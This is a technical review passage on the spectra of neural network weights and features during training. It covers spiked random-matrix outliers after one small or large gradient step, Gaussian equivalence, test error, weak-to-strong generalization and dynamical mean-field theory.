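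What remains is a Gaussian matrix plus an independent spike, and only the strength of the spike is missing. The vector h has length close to 1, so the strength is ηb times the length of Xᵀy/n. This vector is the average of yᵢxᵢ over the examples. Its expected value is b*β, where β is the unit vector along the linear part of the target function and b* is the size of that part. Each of the d coordinates also has a sampling error with variance of about V/n, where V is the mean squared label, that is, the mean square of the target plus the variance of the label noise. Adding up the squares gives

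θ² = η²b²(b*² + (d/n)V)

The 2022 theorem defines θ without the label noise, although a line of the proof includes it. Wang and colleagues (2024) include the noise in the definition, as this report does.

The usual Gaussian formulas now apply. Writing c = N/d, the updated weights have an outlier if θ > c^(1/4), at

ρ = √((1 + θ²)(c + θ²)/θ²)

against a bulk edge of 1 + √c. The other singular values stay where they were. These formulas also hold when N is larger than d. The top right singular vector v̂ is a direction in input space, and its alignment with β tends to

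(v̂·β)² → b*²/(b*² + (d/n)V) · (θ⁴ − c)/(θ²(θ² + 1))

The second factor is the right alignment for Gaussian noise, which measures how well v̂ recovers the direction of the planted spike, Xᵀy. But Xᵀy is only a noisy estimate of β, and the first factor is the squared cosine of the angle between the two. The part of v̂ orthogonal to Xᵀy is random and carries no information about β, so the two squared cosines multiply. The first factor also appears in *Asymptotics of feature learning in two-layer networks after one gradient-step* (2024), as the squared overlap between the learned spike and the target direction.

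### A worked example

Suppose there are as many neurons as input dimensions (N = d), four examples per dimension (n = 4d), and no label noise. The target has mean square 1 and a squared linear part b*² of 0.5. With ηb = 2, θ² is 4 × (0.5 + 0.25) = 3, which puts the outlier at 2.31, above the bulk edge at 2. The alignment between v̂ and Xᵀy is 0.67, as is the alignment between Xᵀy and β, so the alignment between v̂ and β is their product, 0.44. The outlier first appears at θ = 1, when ηb is about 1.15.

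Changing one or two things at a time gives the following:

| Case | Outlier | Alignment with Xᵀy | Alignment with β |
|---|---|---|---|
| Smaller step, ηb = 1 | 2.00 (edge) | 0 | 0 |
| The example, ηb = 2 | 2.31 | 0.67 | 0.44 |
| Larger step, ηb = 4 | 3.75 | 0.92 | 0.61 |
| Ten times as many examples, ηb = 2 | 2.14 | 0.52 | 0.50 |
| Label noise of variance 1, ηb = 2 | 2.50 | 0.75 | 0.375 |
| Target with no linear part, ηb = 4 | 2.50 | 0.75 | 0 |

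The size of the outlier is a poor guide to how much the network has learned. Label noise makes Xᵀy longer, which pushes the outlier further out while reducing its alignment with β. More data shrinks the outlier and improves the alignment, because it reduces the sampling error in Xᵀy. In the last row, the outlier is as large as with noisy labels, but its direction isn't useful. Pure-noise labels would also produce an outlier.

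As η grows, v̂ approaches the direction of Xᵀy, and its alignment with β rises toward the first factor. This limit is 0.67 with four examples per dimension and 0.95 with forty.

Ba and colleagues varied the learning rate and the number of examples in simulations with d = 2,048, tanh activations and a tanh target. The measured alignments closely followed the formula.

The update captures only one direction, even if the target depends on several. Moniri and Hassani (2026), in *Feature Learning in Linear-Width Two-Layer Networks*, study a target that is a sum of functions gₖ(βₖ·x) with orthogonal directions βₖ. The first step captures a single combination of these directions, each weighted by the linear part of its function. If a function has no linear part, as with x² − 1 or x³ − 3x, its direction gets a weight of zero.

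Taking a fixed number of constant-size steps as the network grows gives the same result as a single step whose η is the sum of the separate learning rates, because the gradient stays close to the same rank-one matrix. Moniri and Hassani extend this to two steps whose learning rates grow slowly with the width. In their setting, the second step never adds a new direction if the first rate is constant.

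### From the weights to the feature matrix

A ridge regression on the hidden layer never sees the weights directly, only the activations. Ba and colleagues proved that, for odd activations, the expected covariance of the features after the step is close to

b²W₁W₁ᵀ + (1 − b²)I

so it has an outlier whenever W₁ does. They then conjectured that Gaussian equivalence holds for the actual feature matrix on new examples. Its singular values, and the alignment of its top left singular vector with the new labels, should match those of bX̃W₁ᵀ plus independent noise, where X̃ holds the new examples. Their evidence was a simulation with the softplus activation, a smooth version of ReLU.

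Wang and colleagues proved the conjecture for single-index targets. Their proof assumes that the activation and the target are both smooth and have a linear part but no quadratic part, and that the new examples are independent of those used to train the weights. Once the weights are fixed, each new example gives an independent row of the feature matrix, so the determinant argument from the last section applies with the roles of examples and neurons swapped. The ratio N/n now controls the sampling noise, instead of n/N.

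Let Λ = b²ρ² + 1 − b² be the outlier of the expected covariance, and let ν be its bulk, which is the distribution of b²s² + 1 − b² for the bulk singular values s of W₀. The conjugate kernel, divided by the number of examples, has an outlier if and only if two conditions hold:

θ > c^(1/4)  and  (N/n) ∫ t²/(Λ − t)² dν(t) < 1

The first condition is the condition for an outlier in the weights. The second is the absorption condition again, and it fails if the feature matrix has too few examples to separate the outlier from the sampling noise. When both hold, the layer formula from the last section gives the outlier's position, with N/n in place of n/N.

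Their formula for the alignment between the top left singular vector û and the vector ỹ of new labels simplifies to a product of four factors:

(ỹ·û)²/n → b*² · (v̂·β)² · b²ρ²/Λ · (1 − (N/n) ∫ t²/(Λ − t)² dν(t))

where (v̂·β)² stands for its limit above. Dividing by V turns the left side into a squared cosine. The first factor is the part of the labels that is linear in the input, and the second is the accuracy of the learned direction. The third is the share of the feature variance along the outlier that comes from the linear part of the activation. The last is the loss from having finitely many examples.

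Suppose the activation in the worked example has a linear share b² of 0.8. At ηb = 2, the kernel's outlier is at 4.91 and its bulk ends at 4.21. The squared cosine between û and the labels is 0.5 × 0.44 × 0.96 × 0.90 = 0.19. It cannot exceed 0.5, because û can align only with the linear half of the labels. The outlier in the weights appears at ηb = 1.15 and the one in the features at ηb = 1.37, so between these values the weights have an outlying singular value but the activations do not.

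Wang and colleagues compared the formula's predictions with results from networks of 1,024 tanh neurons on inputs of dimension 2,048, averaged over ten runs. Above the threshold, the alignment with the test labels rose with the learning rate, the number of steps and the number of training examples, as predicted. The target in these runs was softplus, which has a quadratic part, so the theorem does not cover it.

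### What the step does to the test error

Ba and colleagues test whether the new features are better by fitting a new output layer on them with ridge regression, which is least squares with a penalty λ on large weights. They compare the test error with that of the same regression on the random starting features, assuming a single-index target, an odd activation and fresh data for the fit.

For every fixed λ > 0 and every ratio of n, d and N, the error before the step minus the error after it converges to a number that is never negative, and is zero only if η, b or b* is zero. The step therefore reduces the error even when the training set is small and the step has mostly fitted noise. Because the result holds at each λ separately, tuning the penalty for the random features doesn't remove the advantage.

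When there are many examples per dimension, the reduction in error grows with η. As the number of neurons per dimension grows, the reduction shrinks to zero, because a very wide random layer already does nearly as well as a kernel method can in this setting.

Ba and colleagues prove that Gaussian equivalence holds for the test error after any fixed number of steps with a constant η. Ridge regression on the trained features therefore predicts a linear function plus noise, neither of which correlates with the nonlinear part of the target. So the test error cannot fall below the mean square of that nonlinear part, which is the error of the best linear predictor on the raw input. In the worked example this lower bound is 0.5 for all values of η, λ, n and N. The same bound applies to random features and to a wide class of kernels. *A Theory of Non-Linear Feature Learning with One Gradient Step*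 (Moniri, Lee and colleagues, 2023) attributes it to the spike, which carries only the linear part of the target unless the learning rate grows.

So a small first step makes the random features a better linear model. The gain is modest but real, and the step is feature learning in the literal sense that the features now depend on the labels.

Real networks can leave this regime by training longer. In simulations with d = 512, ReLU activations and η = 0.1, the linear theory matched the test error early on. After about 30 steps the network began to learn the nonlinear part of the target, and the theory then overestimated the error. This is consistent with the theorem, which holds the number of steps fixed as the network grows to infinity.

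The guaranteed improvement also depends on the baseline. Bhandarkar and Hanin (2026), in *Investigating the Early Signatures of Feature Learning in Deep Linear Networks*, study one gradient step in a network without nonlinearities and let the width go to infinity first. The step adds a rank-one term to the kernel of every layer. The term's strength in layer ℓ is proportional to ℓ(ℓ + 1)(2ℓ + 1)/6, so it is 14 times as strong in the third layer as in the first. But ridge regression on the new kernel, using the same data, only multiplies the old prediction by a constant of at least 1. This partly undoes the shrinkage caused by the ridge penalty, but it also amplifies noise.

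They prove that if the inputs have no preferred direction, no step size and penalty can beat a well-tuned ridge regression on the original kernel. This is consistent with the improvement found by Ba and colleagues, which also disappears at large width. An advantage returns when the inputs contain a strong spike aligned with the target. For n = 0.2d and a spike that adds ten times the background variance, the proof of this advantage covers ratios of squared alignment to noise variance between about 0.13 and 0.48.

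### Fresh data and a frozen output layer

Two simplifications make these proofs possible. The first is to fit the output layer on fresh data. If the same examples trained the weights and fitted the output layer, the weights would depend on the inputs, and the rows of the feature matrix would depend on one another. Ba and colleagues defend the split as a natural model of pretraining, where the features come from one dataset and the output layer from another.

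Moniri and Hassani's formulas for reused and fresh batches show that the split leaves out the network's partial memorisation of the training labels. Projecting a new example x onto Xᵀy/n gives b*(β·x) plus Gaussian noise. For an example used in the gradient step, the projection has an extra term, (d/n)yᵢ, because xᵢyᵢ is one of the vectors in the average and xᵢ has a squared length of about d. If the labels are pure noise and n = 4d, the projection explains 20% of their variance on the training examples and none on new ones, so alignment with the training labels can be mistaken for learning.

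The extra term can also help. Moniri and Hassani prove that, with growing learning rates, a second step on the same batch can align the weights with β even when the target has no linear part, while a second step on a fresh batch cannot. They simulated the target x³ − 3x with 40,000 examples, 14,000 dimensions and 20,000 neurons, and the second singular vector of the weights aligned with β only when they reused the batch.

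The theorems also simplify training by freezing the output layer. In ordinary training both layers move at every step, and the gradient for each depends on the other. In the theorems, the hⱼ keep their random starting values while the first layer trains, so about half the neurons move along Xᵀy and the other half move against it, by random amounts. The output layer is then set directly to its ridge solution. If the hⱼ moved during the first-layer training, they would come to depend on the data and on W₀, and the separation into an independent spike and a random bulk would need a new proof. *How does feature learning reshape the function space?* (2026) still splits the data and fixes the output layer during the first-layer step, and both restrictions remain common in this line of work.

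## Theorems on one large gradient step

With a constant learning rate, one gradient step improves only the network's linear model of the target. Moniri and colleagues let the rate grow with the number of examples n, as η = n^α with α between 0 and 1/2. The weight matrix still gains a single outlier, because the gradient is still nearly rank one. But the feature matrix gains several, and each new one corresponds to a higher power of the projection the network has learned.

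### Counting the outliers

Let g = Xᵀy/n be the vector that the gradient adds, in different amounts, to every neuron. After the step, neuron j receives from a new example x the input

wⱼ·x + s,  where s = ηb·hⱼ·(g·x)

and wⱼ is its random starting vector. The first term behaves like a standard Gaussian variable ξ, so the neuron's typical response to x is the average of σ(ξ + s) over ξ. The Hermite expansion turns this average into a power series in s, because the k-th Hermite polynomial, shifted by s and averaged, leaves only a multiple of s^k:

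average of σ(ξ + s) = a₁s + a₂s²/√2 + a₃s³/√6 + …

Each term contributes a rank-one matrix to the features. For the k-th term, the entry for example i and neuron j is a constant times η^k · (g·xᵢ)^k · hⱼ^k, a column of powers multiplied by a row of powers. Its only nonzero singular value is the product of their lengths and the constant:

- The n numbers (g·xᵢ)^k are of order 1, so the column has length of order √n.
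- The N numbers hⱼ^k are of order N^(−k/2), so the row has length of order N^((1−k)/2).

The bulk of the feature matrix ends at a singular value of order √n. Since N is proportional to n, the size of the k-th term relative to the bulk is of order

η^k · n^((1−k)/2) = n^(kα − (k−1)/2)

This grows with n if α > (k−1)/(2k) and shrinks if α is smaller. The thresholds for the first four powers are 0, 1/4, 1/3 and 3/8, and they approach 1/2 as k increases. If α lies between (ℓ−1)/(2ℓ) and ℓ/(2ℓ+2), exactly ℓ terms outgrow the bulk.

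| α | Number of outliers | Learning rate for n = 10,000, ignoring constants |
|---|---|---|
| 0 to 1/4 | 1 | 1 to 10 |
| 1/4 to 1/3 | 2 | 10 to 22 |
| 1/3 to 3/8 | 3 | 22 to 32 |
| 3/8 to 2/5 | 4 | 32 to 40 |

Guionnet and colleagues found the same exponents for a nonlinearity applied to a spiked matrix. The exponents match because, in both cases, raising a small rank-one signal to the k-th power shrinks it.

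The argument so far concerns only average responses. Individual responses deviate from the average by order η/√N, and the matrix of these deviations has a largest singular value of order η, up to logarithms. This value is small compared with √n when α is below 1/2, so the bulk keeps its untrained shape. Moniri and colleagues prove that the trained feature matrix equals the untrained one plus the ℓ rank-one terms, up to an error negligible compared with the bulk.

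They also prove that the top ℓ left singular vectors span the same space, in the limit, as the first ℓ powers of the learned projection. The theorem is about the whole space because the powers are not all orthogonal; the cube of a Gaussian variable, for example, is correlated with the variable itself. The proof doesn't need the exact formulas of Benaych-Georges and Nadakuditi, because these outliers grow without limit relative to the bulk, and the classical bound on the rotation of singular vectors is good enough for such strong signals.

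The count of ℓ outliers assumes that the activation has all Hermite terms up to order ℓ. Tanh has no quadratic term, so a tanh network gains no second outlier when α passes 1/4. At the boundary values of α, the newest term is of the same order as the bulk, and whether it produces an outlier should depend on constants, as for any spike of fixed strength. Moniri and colleagues leave those cases open.

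The same arithmetic applies to the weights after a second large step. Moniri and Hassani show that if the two learning rates grow like N^(α₁) and N^(α₂), the k-th new term in the weight matrix has size N^(α₂ − k(1/2 − α₁)). The second step can therefore add up to ⌊α₂/(1/2 − α₁)⌋ directions if the activation has enough Hermite terms.

### Two outliers in a simulation

Moniri and colleagues simulated the case η = n^0.29, whose exponent lies between the boundaries 1/4 and 1/3, so there should be two outliers. They used 1,000 examples, 300 input dimensions, 500 neurons and a centred ReLU activation. The target was x + x² − 1, where x is the input's projection onto the true direction, plus noise of variance 0.5. Two singular values stood apart from the bulk. The left singular vector of the first aligned with the learned projection, and that of the second aligned with the square of the learned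 projection.

The learning rate in this simulation is only 7.4. The second term exceeds the bulk by a factor of order n^0.08, which is 1.7 for n = 1,000 and only 3 for a million examples. The sharp steps in the table apply to enormous networks, but in networks of ordinary size, constant factors matter as much as exponents.

The learned direction is also imperfect. As after a small step, the alignment between g and β tends to

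A = b*²/(b*² + (d/n)V)

with V the mean squared label. In this simulation A is about 0.49. Both outliers inherit this error, since both are built from g·x instead of β·x.

### Training and test errors

Once the feature matrix has this form, Moniri and colleagues can compute what happens when ridge regression fits a new output layer on fresh data. They first prove that replacing the trained features by the untrained ones plus ℓ spikes changes neither the training loss nor the test error in the limit. They then apply Gaussian equivalence to the untrained part only. For one and two outliers, the formulas for the drop in test error reduce to

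one outlier: Γ₁ · b*² · A
two outliers: Γ₁ · b*² · A + Γ₂ · q* · A²

Here q* is the variance of the quadratic part of the target, and Γ₁ and Γ₂ depend on the activation, the penalty and the ratios of n, d and N, but not on the target. The decrease in training loss has the same form.

With one outlier, only the linear part of the target helps, and the rest acts as noise through V. With two outliers, the network also learns some of the quadratic part. The factor A² appears because two Gaussian variables with correlation ρ have quadratic parts with correlation ρ², so errors in the learned direction reduce the correlation more at higher degrees. In the worked example for a small step, A was 0.67 with four examples per dimension and 0.95 with forty, so A² is 0.44 and 0.91.

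If the target has no linear part, A is zero and the step changes nothing in the limit, however many outliers it creates. A target like x² − 1 therefore still can't be learned, even though the step creates a quadratic outlier that would help with a target like x + x² − 1. The higher powers help only if the linear part first lets the step find the direction.

The errors stay constant within each range of α and drop only at the boundaries. The ridge penalty already has no effect on an outlier that grows without limit, so making the outlier larger does not reduce the errors further.

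To test the quadratic part, Moniri and colleagues compared two targets with the same linear part and the same V. One added noise of variance 1 to the linear part, and the other added a quadratic term of the same variance. As the learning rate rose, the two errors fell together until α reached about 1/4. Between 1/4 and 1/3, the error for the quadratic target fell further and the two curves separated. This agrees with the formulas, although they note that convergence to the limit can be slow.

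### The largest useful rate

When η is proportional to √N, every term in the power series becomes an outlier and the argument above no longer applies. Ba and colleagues proved that for certain targets, ridge regression on the features after such a step beats the best linear predictor, which is impossible after a small step. Their result does not give the exact error.

*Asymptotics of feature learning in two-layer networks after one gradient-step*, by Hugo Cui and colleagues, gives an exact formula by replacing the trained network with a simpler one. In their spiked random-feature model, the first-layer weights are a random matrix plus one planted spike, and only the output layer learns. Suppose that all output weights start at 1/√N and that η = η₁√N for a fixed η₁. Every neuron then moves by the same vector η₁bg, plus a remainder of its own. Three numbers describe the equivalent model:

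- The length r of the shared spike is η₁b·√(b*² + (d/n)V).
- The alignment of the spike with β is A, as before.
- The variance of the random part rises from 1 to 1 + η₁² · (d/n)V · (variance of σ′(ξ)).

The last number comes from the part of the gradient that is negligible at small learning rates but becomes comparable to the starting weights at a rate of order √N. For a tanh network with η₁ = 2, four examples per dimension, b*² = 0.5 and V = 1, the spike has length 1.05 and the variance rises by 10%.

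Gaussian equivalence fails in this model because the spike shifts every neuron's input by an amount that does not vanish. Let x_v be the component of the example x along the spike. A neuron's average response μ₀(x_v) is then the average of σ(ξ + r·x_v), with the variance of ξ adjusted to the new value. This function is nonlinear in x_v, so a linear map plus Gaussian noise cannot reproduce it.

Dandi, Krzakala and colleagues (2023), in *How Two-Layer Neural Networks Learn, One (Giant) Step at a Time*, proved a replacement, the conditional version of Gaussian equivalence. Cui and colleagues write it out for the spiked model. Neuron j's activation can be replaced by

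μ₀(x_v) + μ₁(x_v)·(wⱼ·x) + μ₂(x_v)·noise

without changing the limiting test error of ridge regression. For any fixed value of x_v, this is the ordinary recipe of a linear map plus independent Gaussian noise. The difference is that the coefficients change from one example to the next. If r = 0 they are constants, and the ordinary equivalence returns. The repair that Wen and colleagues made for random features follows the same idea.

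The trained network can therefore learn nonlinear functions of x_v, but its output remains linear in the other directions. Cui and colleagues derive the test error from this model using the replica method, which is not rigorous. In simulations with 2,000 input dimensions and tanh activations, the errors of the original two-layer networks closely followed the predicted curves. With enough data in the first step, the networks beat the best linear predictor, whose error is 0.064 for a sine target.

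However, one step does not let the network learn every function of x_v. With unlimited data in the first step, the spike points exactly along β. If the output weights are also equal, the lowest possible error lies between that of the best multiple of μ₀(x_v) and that of the best combination of μ₀(x_v) and x_v·μ₁(x_v). The fit is perfect only in special cases. For example, if the activation and the target are both the error function erf, then μ₀(x_v) = erf(r·x_v/√3), which equals the target when r = √3.

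Varied output weights give the network more functions to combine. A neuron with output weight hⱼ receives a shift proportional to hⱼ, so each distinct value of hⱼ contributes its own pair of functions.

### A bulk with a longer tail

Dandi, Pesce and colleagues (2024), in *A Random Matrix Theory Perspective on the Spectrum of Learned Features*, replaced the replica calculation with a proof. They assume an odd activation, a target with a linear part, output weights that initially take a fixed number m of different values, and a first batch of at least d^(1+ε) samples for some small ε > 0. After the step, the weights equal the starting weights plus a spike exactly along β, with an error whose largest singular value goes to zero. From this they derive the limiting spectrum of the features and the exact test error.

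If the first batch is proportional to d, the covariance of the gradient's remainder has preferred directions, so treating the remainder as isotropic noise, as Cui and colleagues do, is only an approximation. The simulations suggest that the difference matters little for the test error, but the proof's condition on the batch excludes this case.

The spectrum has up to m very large outliers, which come from the functions μ₀, one for each value of the output weights. The series has infinitely many powers, but the row for the k-th power contains the numbers hⱼ^k, so if hⱼ takes only m values, all these rows lie in a space of dimension m. With equal output weights, they are all multiples of the same row, and the whole series produces a single outlier.

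Training also changes the bulk. In Dandi and colleagues' example with a ReLU activation and a sine target, its support is wider and its tail longer than before. They attribute this to the polynomial spikes, which grow in number and merge with the old bulk as α approaches 1/2.

The conditional equivalence explains the wider bulk more directly. The coefficients μ₁ and μ₂ depend on x_v, so the rows of the feature matrix no longer have equal variance. For a typical example, an untrained ReLU neuron has a variance of 0.34 across starting weights. After a large step, the variance approaches 1 for examples with a large positive shift, where nearly all neurons are active, and 0 for examples with a large negative shift, where nearly all are inactive. Unequal row variances widen the bulk, as they do in any noise matrix.

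After a small gradient step, a singular value beyond the edge of the untrained features' bulk is a sign of a spike, because that bulk is still a valid noise reference. With a large step, learning changes the bulk itself, so a singular value beyond the old edge may belong to the new bulk.

Dandi and colleagues fitted a tanh target with ReLU networks of 2,048 neurons, averaging over five runs. The test error dropped considerably when the output weights took two or four distinct values instead of one. The theory's predictions matched the simulations, even though the theory requires an odd activation and ReLU is not odd. Dandi and colleagues leave open the case of continuously distributed output weights, which is the usual initialisation.

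### How many directions one step can learn

All the outliers so far are functions of one projection. Real targets may depend on several directions, and Dandi and colleagues (2023) determine how many of them a single gradient step can recover. That number depends on the lowest degree k at which the target's Hermite expansion has a non-zero term.

If the batch is smaller than d^k by a factor of d^ε for any fixed ε > 0, the part of each neuron's weight vector that lies in the relevant directions vanishes in the limit. With a batch of order d^k, and a learning rate larger by a factor of d^((k−1)/2) to make up for the weaker gradient, the neurons align with the target, but only along the directions that appear in the degree-k term.

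For k = 1, this is a single direction, the gradient of the linear part, and more data does not add another. For k = 2, a batch of order d² lets different neurons specialise in different directions.

Dandi and colleagues show the difference with a sum of the same function applied to two orthogonal directions, using 40 neurons, 512 dimensions and 512² examples. When the function was linear, all the gradients lay along the line halfway between the two directions. When it was quadratic, they spread over the whole plane. For a cubic function, the neurons learned the directions only with a batch of order d³, not d².

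Most targets have both a linear part and higher-degree parts, and the linear part dominates the gradient. To learn the higher-degree parts in a single step, one must first subtract an estimate of the linear part from the labels. In a simulation with 1,024 ReLU neurons and a target of mixed degree, this correction brought the test error below that of a quadratic kernel once n reached about d². Without it, the error plateaued at a higher level.

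Learning one direction can still help a network fit a function of two. For both targets z₁ + z₁z₂ and z₁ + z₂z₃, where the zᵢ are different coordinates of the input, one large step with n proportional to d aligns the weights with z₁ only. But the first target is linear in z₂ when z₁ is fixed, so a wide network can fit it through the term μ₁(x_v)·(wⱼ·x). In simulations with 256 dimensions, the step reduced the test error far below that of random features for the first target but not for the second. By the theorem, the error for the second target is at least 1, which is the variance of z₂z₃.

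If the activation is odd, μ₁ is an even function, so a tanh network could fit z₁²z₂ in this way but not z₁z₂. With a suitable activation, the output layer can learn z₁z₂ even though the weights have no outlier along z₂. The number of outlying directions in the weights is therefore a poor measure of which functions the network can represent.

### An application to weak-to-strong generalization

In weak-to-strong generalization, a strong model learns from a weaker model's labels and sometimes outperforms it. Researchers study this partly as a stand-in for people supervising AI systems more capable than themselves. In *On the Mechanisms of Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, Moniri and Hassani (2025) use the signal-plus-noise form of the weights to explain how the strong model can outperform the weak one. They use constant learning rates, so their explanation relies on the rank-one gradient, not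 the polynomial outliers.

In Moniri and Hassani's nonlinear model, the target is the sum of an easy function and a hard function, each depending on a different direction. The easy function has a linear part and the hard one has none. The teacher starts from random weights and takes one gradient step on true labels, which produces a spike that points partly along the easy function's direction and not along the hard function's. The student starts from random weights plus a spike along the hard function's direction, which represents earlier training on related tasks, and takes one step on the teacher's labels. They prove that the student's weights then align with both directions.

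The theorem measures alignment by the length of Wβ, which is already about √(N/d) for random weights, so the statement that it tends to zero for the teacher's hard direction cannot hold literally. The conclusion makes sense for the spikes that training adds. Even so, it concerns the weights and not the test error, and the student's knowledge of the hard direction is an assumption of the model.

A linear version of the argument does analyze the error. The teacher and student are both ridge regressions, but the student's penalty is much weaker along one spike direction, whose correlation with the true coefficients is ζ. Compared with an ordinary penalty, this lowers the student's limiting error by ζ² times a nonnegative quantity.

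Without the spike, no student can beat a teacher with the optimal penalty. In simulations with 500 dimensions and 2,000 examples for each model, a student with a small ζ never beat the teacher, but one with a large enough ζ did for some penalties. A student whose features already contain the right direction can thus correct the teacher's errors, even though it trains only on the teacher's labels.

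## Calculations and simulations of longer training

The theorem for a small first step assumes that the spike is independent of the starting weights W₀. When both layers train, this independence ends at the second step. The first step changes the output weights by an amount that depends on W₀, and the next gradient for the first layer contains those output weights. The spikes then depend on the noise they are added to, so the formulas of Benaych-Georges and Nadakuditi no longer apply directly.

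### A spike made from the noise

The signal can depend on the noise after only two training steps. In a two-layer linear network trained on a single example v of length 1, the first-step gradient for the first layer is a multiple of hvᵀ, where h holds the output weights. The gradient for h is a multiple of W₀v, where W₀ is the first layer's random initial weight matrix. After that step, h includes a multiple of W₀v, so the second step adds a multiple of W₀vvᵀ to the first layer. The left vector of this spike, W₀v, comes from the noise.

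Now add only this term to a square noise matrix Z with entries of variance 1/q:

M = Z + κZvvᵀ = Z(I + κvvᵀ)

The vector Zv has length close to 1, so the spike has strength κ. An independent spike in a square matrix needs a strength above 1 to produce an outlier, but this spike depends on Z, and a smaller strength is enough. The rescaled rows of M are samples from a distribution whose covariance matrix has one eigenvalue of (1 + κ)² and the rest equal to 1. By the results for covariance matrices, an outlier appears when that eigenvalue exceeds 2, which requires only κ > 0.41. At κ = 1, this spike gives an outlier at 2.31, whereas an independent spike would still be at the edge of 2.

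If κ is negative, the spike cancels part of the noise before it adds anything, and its strength has to exceed 2.41 for it to escape. κ has the same sign as the product of the network's errors at the two steps. Early in training the errors usually keep their sign, so κ is usually positive and the dependence helps the spike escape.

### Dynamical mean-field theory

After many training steps in a deep nonlinear network, the dependence is too complicated for this trick to work. *Spectral Dynamics in Deep Networks* (Lauditi, Pehlevan and Bordelon, 2026) handles this case with dynamical mean-field theory, a method physicists developed for disordered magnets. The method replaces a very large system of interacting parts with a single typical part, subject to the average effect of all the others.

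In their setup, training adds S rank-one terms to a random matrix W₀. Each term is a product gφᵀ, where φ holds the activations entering the layer and g holds the error signals coming back from the output. S stays fixed while the matrix grows. Both φ and g may depend on W₀, but only through the vectors that W₀ produced when it acted on earlier activations and error signals. In the limit, the neurons behave like independent copies of one random process, and two kinds of average describe everything:

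- The correlation function C(t, s) is the average over neurons of a quantity at step t times the same quantity at step s. It fixes the covariance of the random input that a typical neuron receives over time.
- The response function R(t, s) is the average change at step t caused by a small push to that random input at step s. It captures the way a neuron's past signals come back to it through the same random weights.

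The averages determine the random process, and the process determines the averages, so the two have to be solved together.

A further calculation of the same kind gives the spectrum. Lauditi and colleagues follow an auxiliary vector that evolves under WᵀW, and use its response to a push to locate the eigenvalues. Because S is fixed, the bulk keeps the Marchenko–Pastur shape it had at initialisation. Outliers sit at the points z outside the bulk where

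det A(z) = 0

Here A(z) is a 4S × 4S matrix built from C, R and the Marchenko–Pastur law. As in the 2011 theorem, a problem with thousands of dimensions reduces to a determinant of fixed size.

The one-spike case shows what the response functions do. For a square matrix with independent signal and noise, both response functions are zero, and the determinant condition reduces to the familiar D(z) = 1/θ². If g depends on the noise and φ does not, the condition becomes

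D(z) = 1/(θ² + 2r)

where r is the response of g, with φ scaled to have mean square 1. In the example above, θ and r both equal κ. The denominator is then κ² + 2κ, or (1 + κ)² − 1, which gives the same threshold of 0.41 as the covariance theorem.

Adding spikes one step at a time shows how the outliers change throughout training. Lauditi and colleagues define the BBP time as the first step at which the determinant has a root outside the bulk, which is when the first outlier separates from the bulk.

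The derivation averages over W₀ with a path integral and keeps only the dominant contribution. Nobody has rigorously justified these steps for this spectral problem, but simulations and special cases like the one above support the result.

### Where the fixed bulk holds

Lauditi and colleagues first consider networks whose width goes to infinity while the input dimension, batch size and number of steps stay fixed. They trained tanh networks with three hidden layers on a single-index target, z + z²/2, with ten-dimensional inputs. The largest eigenvalue of the hidden weights closely followed the theory's prediction during training. With small random batches, the eigenvalue moved erratically, and the theory also predicted these movements when given the same batches.

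They also study deep linear networks in the proportional limit, with a fixed number of outputs. The bulk again stays in place, and about as many outliers emerge as there are outputs.

The determinant takes too much computation for realistic networks. Every example in every batch adds a spike, so 1,000 steps with batches of 128 give S = 128,000 and a matrix A(z) with more than half a million rows. The test on images is therefore only qualitative. Lauditi and colleagues trained residual convolutional networks of widths from 256 to 2,048 on CIFAR-10, a dataset of small images in ten classes. They reshaped the weights of one convolution into a matrix and computed its singular values at several times during training. The bulk did not move, but a few outliers moved out of it, along nearly the same path at every width.

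This supports the picture of a fixed bulk with a few moving outliers, but it doesn't test the formula for the outliers' positions. The evidence for that formula comes only from the smaller networks.

### Where the whole bulk changes

The description of trained spectra as the initial bulk plus a few outliers fails for two larger tasks. Lauditi and colleagues trained a residual network of width 256 on ImageNet, which has 1,000 classes. After about 100,000 images, the test loss began to fall, the bulk in the first residual block shifted toward smaller values, and a tail grew beyond the Marchenko–Pastur edge. They then trained GPT-style language models with six layers and widths from 192 to 1,536 on 4 billion tokens of web text. The trained spectra did not fit the description at any width.

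They attribute the change to the number of outputs. Each output contributes its own direction to the gradient, and a language model with a vocabulary of about 50,000 tokens has far more outputs than neurons per layer. The update then has extensive rank, and a fixed-size determinant can't describe it. This explanation is plausible, but the experiments don't isolate the effect of the number of outputs, because the optimiser changed too. The ImageNet network used Adam, which rescales every entry of the gradient separately and can raise its rank, whereas the CIFAR-10 networks used plain stochastic gradient descent.

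A toy model shows that many outputs are sufficient. It is a two-layer linear network with C outputs and d inputs, after one gradient step on unlimited data. When the network is very wide, all eigenvalues of the scaled matrix W₀ᵀW₀ are close to 1 before the step. The step adds a random matrix of rank min(C, d), and the top of the spectrum moves to

1 + γ²(1 + √(d/C))²

where γ measures the size of the step. With γ = 1 and four outputs per input dimension, the eigenvalues spread over the range from 1.25 to 3.25. Every one of them has moved, so no part of the old bulk is left to serve as a noise reference. With one output for every 100 input dimensions, 99% of the eigenvalues stay at 1, and the other 1% form a separate band between 82 and 122. The familiar picture returns as the number of outputs falls.

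The same model gives a correction for finite width. With γ = 1 and C = 4d, the top edge is about 33% higher at ten neurons per input dimension than in an infinitely wide network. Lauditi and colleagues solve the model for only one step and leave open the calculation for longer training with many outputs.

### Two ways to scale with width

Practitioners often tune the learning rate on a small network and reuse it on a large one. This works only if the two networks train alike, which depends on how the output and the learning rate scale with the width N.

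Lauditi and colleagues compare two ways of scaling a network's output with its width N. The NTK parameterization divides the output by √N. It is named after the neural tangent kernel, which compares two examples through the gradients of the network's outputs. Under this parameterization, the kernel stops changing during training as the width goes to infinity. The maximal update parameterization (μP) divides the output by N and raises the learning rate to compensate, so the features keep changing during training at any width.

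Under μP, one training step adds a term whose singular value is of order √N. The bulk edge is also of order √N when the weights have entries of order 1, so the ratio between the two doesn't depend on N. Under the NTK parameterization, the singular values added early in training are smaller by a factor of √N, so a step that produces an outlier in a narrow network may not produce one in a wide network.

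Calculations for deep linear networks in the proportional limit agree with this estimate. The escape time and the later growth of the outlier are nearly independent of width under μP. Under the NTK parameterization, they depend strongly on width until the network is wide enough to behave like a frozen kernel.

Gradient descent on a squared error multiplies the error along each kernel direction by 1 − ηλ at every step, where η is the learning rate and λ is the matching eigenvalue. Training diverges if ηλ stays above 2. In a two-layer linear network with unlimited data, the kernel's eigenvalues are those of the scaled WᵀW plus a constant, so the outlier in the weights determines the largest stable learning rate. In the simulations, that rate varied only weakly with width under μP, as the theory predicted. This gives a reason why a learning rate tuned on a small network can work on a wider one,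 though so far only for linear networks.

### Step size and the time of escape

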